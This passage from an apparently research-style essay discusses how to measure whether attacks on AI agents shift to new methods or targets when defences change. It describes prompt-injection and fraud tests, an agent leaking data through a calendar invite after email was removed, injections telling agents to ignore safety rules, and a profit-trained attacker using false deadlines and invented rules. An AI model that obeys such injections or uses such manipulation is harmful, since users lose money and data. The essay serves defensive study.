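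Researchers could study displacement by running several hundred decoy agents that differ only in what they appear to hold or be allowed to do. Some would have a cloud key, some permission to make purchases, some both and some neither. After a few months, the researchers would remove the keys from a random half of the decoys that had them. If attackers then asked those same decoys to make purchases more often, that would suggest tactical displacement. If attacks increased on the decoys that still had keys, that would suggest target displacement. Attackers would need some way to see the change, such as a list of each agent's tools.

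Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoys wait for attackers to connect to them. To study indirect injection, researchers would need decoys that read web pages and emails as a real agent does. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attackers may also recognise decoys and avoid them. Such avoidance would bias the results if a decoy with a key looked more suspicious than one without.

Developers can also put decoys inside real agents. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes fake tools with names that suggest administrative access or a way to extract keys. No ordinary task needs these tools, so the system treats any call to one as a confirmed injection. Fraudulent purchases would be harder to catch this way, because an agent might also call a fake purchasing tool to make a legitimate purchase.

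### Successful attacks by another route

A test that checks for only one kind of success can miss a change of method. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested a defence that removed dangerous tools, including email, from an agent built on GPT-4o mini. The measured attack success rate fell from 40% to zero. But in one run the agent still sent information to the attacker by adding the attacker's address to a calendar event. The test counted this run as a successful defence because it checked only for an email.

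The attacker's request stayed the same and the agent found another way to carry it out, so this is not displacement in the usual sense. But a study of real attacks could avoid similar gaps by defining each outcome separately. The benchmark in *Who Pays the Price?* does this for disclosing information, making a purchase, cancelling an order and inflating an order. For example, it counts an induced purchase only if the agent completes the checkout.

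### Counting money as well as attacks

The number of successful attacks can rise while losses fall. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, tested agents against a simulated fraudster who sent them messages while posing as someone the user trusted. In one version the fraudster used only persuasion, and in the other also told the agent to ignore its safety rules. These results are from the Chinese-language tasks:

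| Model | Success, persuasion only | Success, with injection | Average loss, persuasion only | Average loss, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-2.5 | 36.2% | 66.2% | ¥864 | ¥577 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 76.9% | ¥3,094 | ¥674 |
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | ¥67 | ¥437 |

Adding the injection made the fraudster succeed much more often against Kimi-2.5, but the average loss fell by a third. One possible reason is that a leaked password counts as a success but not as a monetary loss. A study that measured only money would miss those leaks, so studies should record both successes and losses.

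In the earlier example, displacement cancelled a quarter of the gain, measured in attacks. Suppose that losses from the protected agents fell from $20,000 to $3,000, while losses from the unprotected agents rose from $40,000 to $50,000. With the control group still at 1,000 attacks, a quotient based on losses would be about −0.59. Displacement would then have cancelled about 59% of the gain, perhaps because the thieves who moved were the most skilled.

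Measuring value can also reveal attacks that don't look like attacks. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) trained an automated attacker using only its profit from a target agent as the training signal. In one game, the two sides had to agree on how to split 100 units, and each had costs of 30. Before training, the attacker made an average profit of 20.5 against GPT-OSS-120B. After training, it made 65 and the target lost 25, although the target could have refused the deal and lost nothing.

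The trained attacker mostly used false deadlines, invented rules and other negotiating tricks rather than typical prompt injections. If thieves who could no longer steal keys turned to such tricks, a scan for known injection phrases would miss the new attacks and record a fall in the total.

Researchers should also distinguish the victim's loss from the attacker's gain, because the two can differ widely, as they did in Wang and Saxena's trading experiment. The attacker's gain helps predict where attacks will move, and the victim's loss shows whether the move made things worse.

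Some harms, such as a leaked payroll file, have no obvious price. *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights* (Wheeler, 2020) describes how to give more serious crimes more weight in a related test for displacement. Owiredu-Ashley's seven-level scale could help set the weights, since its levels depend on whether an action can be reversed, affects other people or gives someone new access. But the levels only rank the harms, so researchers would still have to decide how much worse one level is than another.

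### What could mislead

A company that improves its detector may find more attacks even if attackers are doing nothing new. Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 injections through Common Crawl, of which 5,408 were in HTTP headers. A company that had scanned everything except headers and then added them would have seen its count rise by about 80%, even if the web had not changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by saving the original data and running the same detector over the whole period. Google repeated its scan on several editions of the archive, which makes its reported rise in malicious injections more credible.

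**Displaced attacks in the control group.** Suppose that 30 of the 40 attacks prevented in the first example moved elsewhere, 10 to the unprotected agents and 20 to the control group. The control count would rise from 1,000 to 1,020, and the quotient would be −0.14. Researchers would conclude that about a seventh of the gain was displaced, when the true share was three-quarters.

A single large theft could make displacement appear or disappear in a small study. The largest loss in one conversation in He and colleagues' tests was more than ¥40,000. Spread over the 160 Chinese tasks, a loss of ¥40,000 adds ¥250 to the average, which is more than GPT-6's whole average loss in the version without injection. Researchers could report the results both with and without the largest losses, since reporting them only without would hide the thefts that matter most.

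A vendor usually can't see attacks on its competitors' agents. Guerette advises police to get records from neighbouring departments when crime may have moved outside their area. Vendors could send monthly counts to a neutral organisation, using the same definitions of theft and misuse, without revealing their customers' names or messages. Banks and payment companies would also need to take part, because they may be the only ones to see that a thief has switched from attacking agents to deceiving people.

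Even accurate counts don't show that the same people moved. Guerette suggests checking whether known offenders turn up in places where displacement might occur. Attackers on the web sometimes reuse text, domains or payment accounts, which is how Zscaler connected several scam sites. If a cryptocurrency wallet linked to key theft began to appear in requests for purchases soon after agents stopped holding keys, that would be much stronger evidence that attackers had switched than a rise in the total.

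### Data for a first test

Common Crawl is the easiest place to start, because anyone can search its past editions. Researchers could choose a date when a large vendor stopped giving keys to its agents, then check whether attackers began using hidden text to request purchases instead of keys. They would probably find too few cases to tell, since Khodayari and colleagues found so few injections meant to steal data. Google also notes that the archive leaves out major social media sites.

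Owiredu-Ashley has released the logs of the agent tests, which cover 410 scored runs. Researchers could use them to check how often an agent finds another route when a defence removes a tool. The logs can't show where real attackers would go, because the tests used a fixed set of attacks.

Google's records of stolen login cookies could support a better test, because Chrome now ties some cookies to a single computer and leaves others unprotected. Google could check whether thefts of unprotected cookies rose as the protection spread. This would test how online thieves respond when a reward is removed, but not how people who attack agents respond. Outsiders would need Google's help to do it.

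A laboratory test would be quicker. Researchers could give a profit-seeking attack program like the one built by Wang and colleagues a fixed number of attempts to divide among several agents, then remove the keys from some of those agents. They could see whether the program switched to false orders, chose other agents or stopped because no attack was profitable. The result would show which alternatives were profitable for that program, but a human thief might not know about them or be willing to try them.
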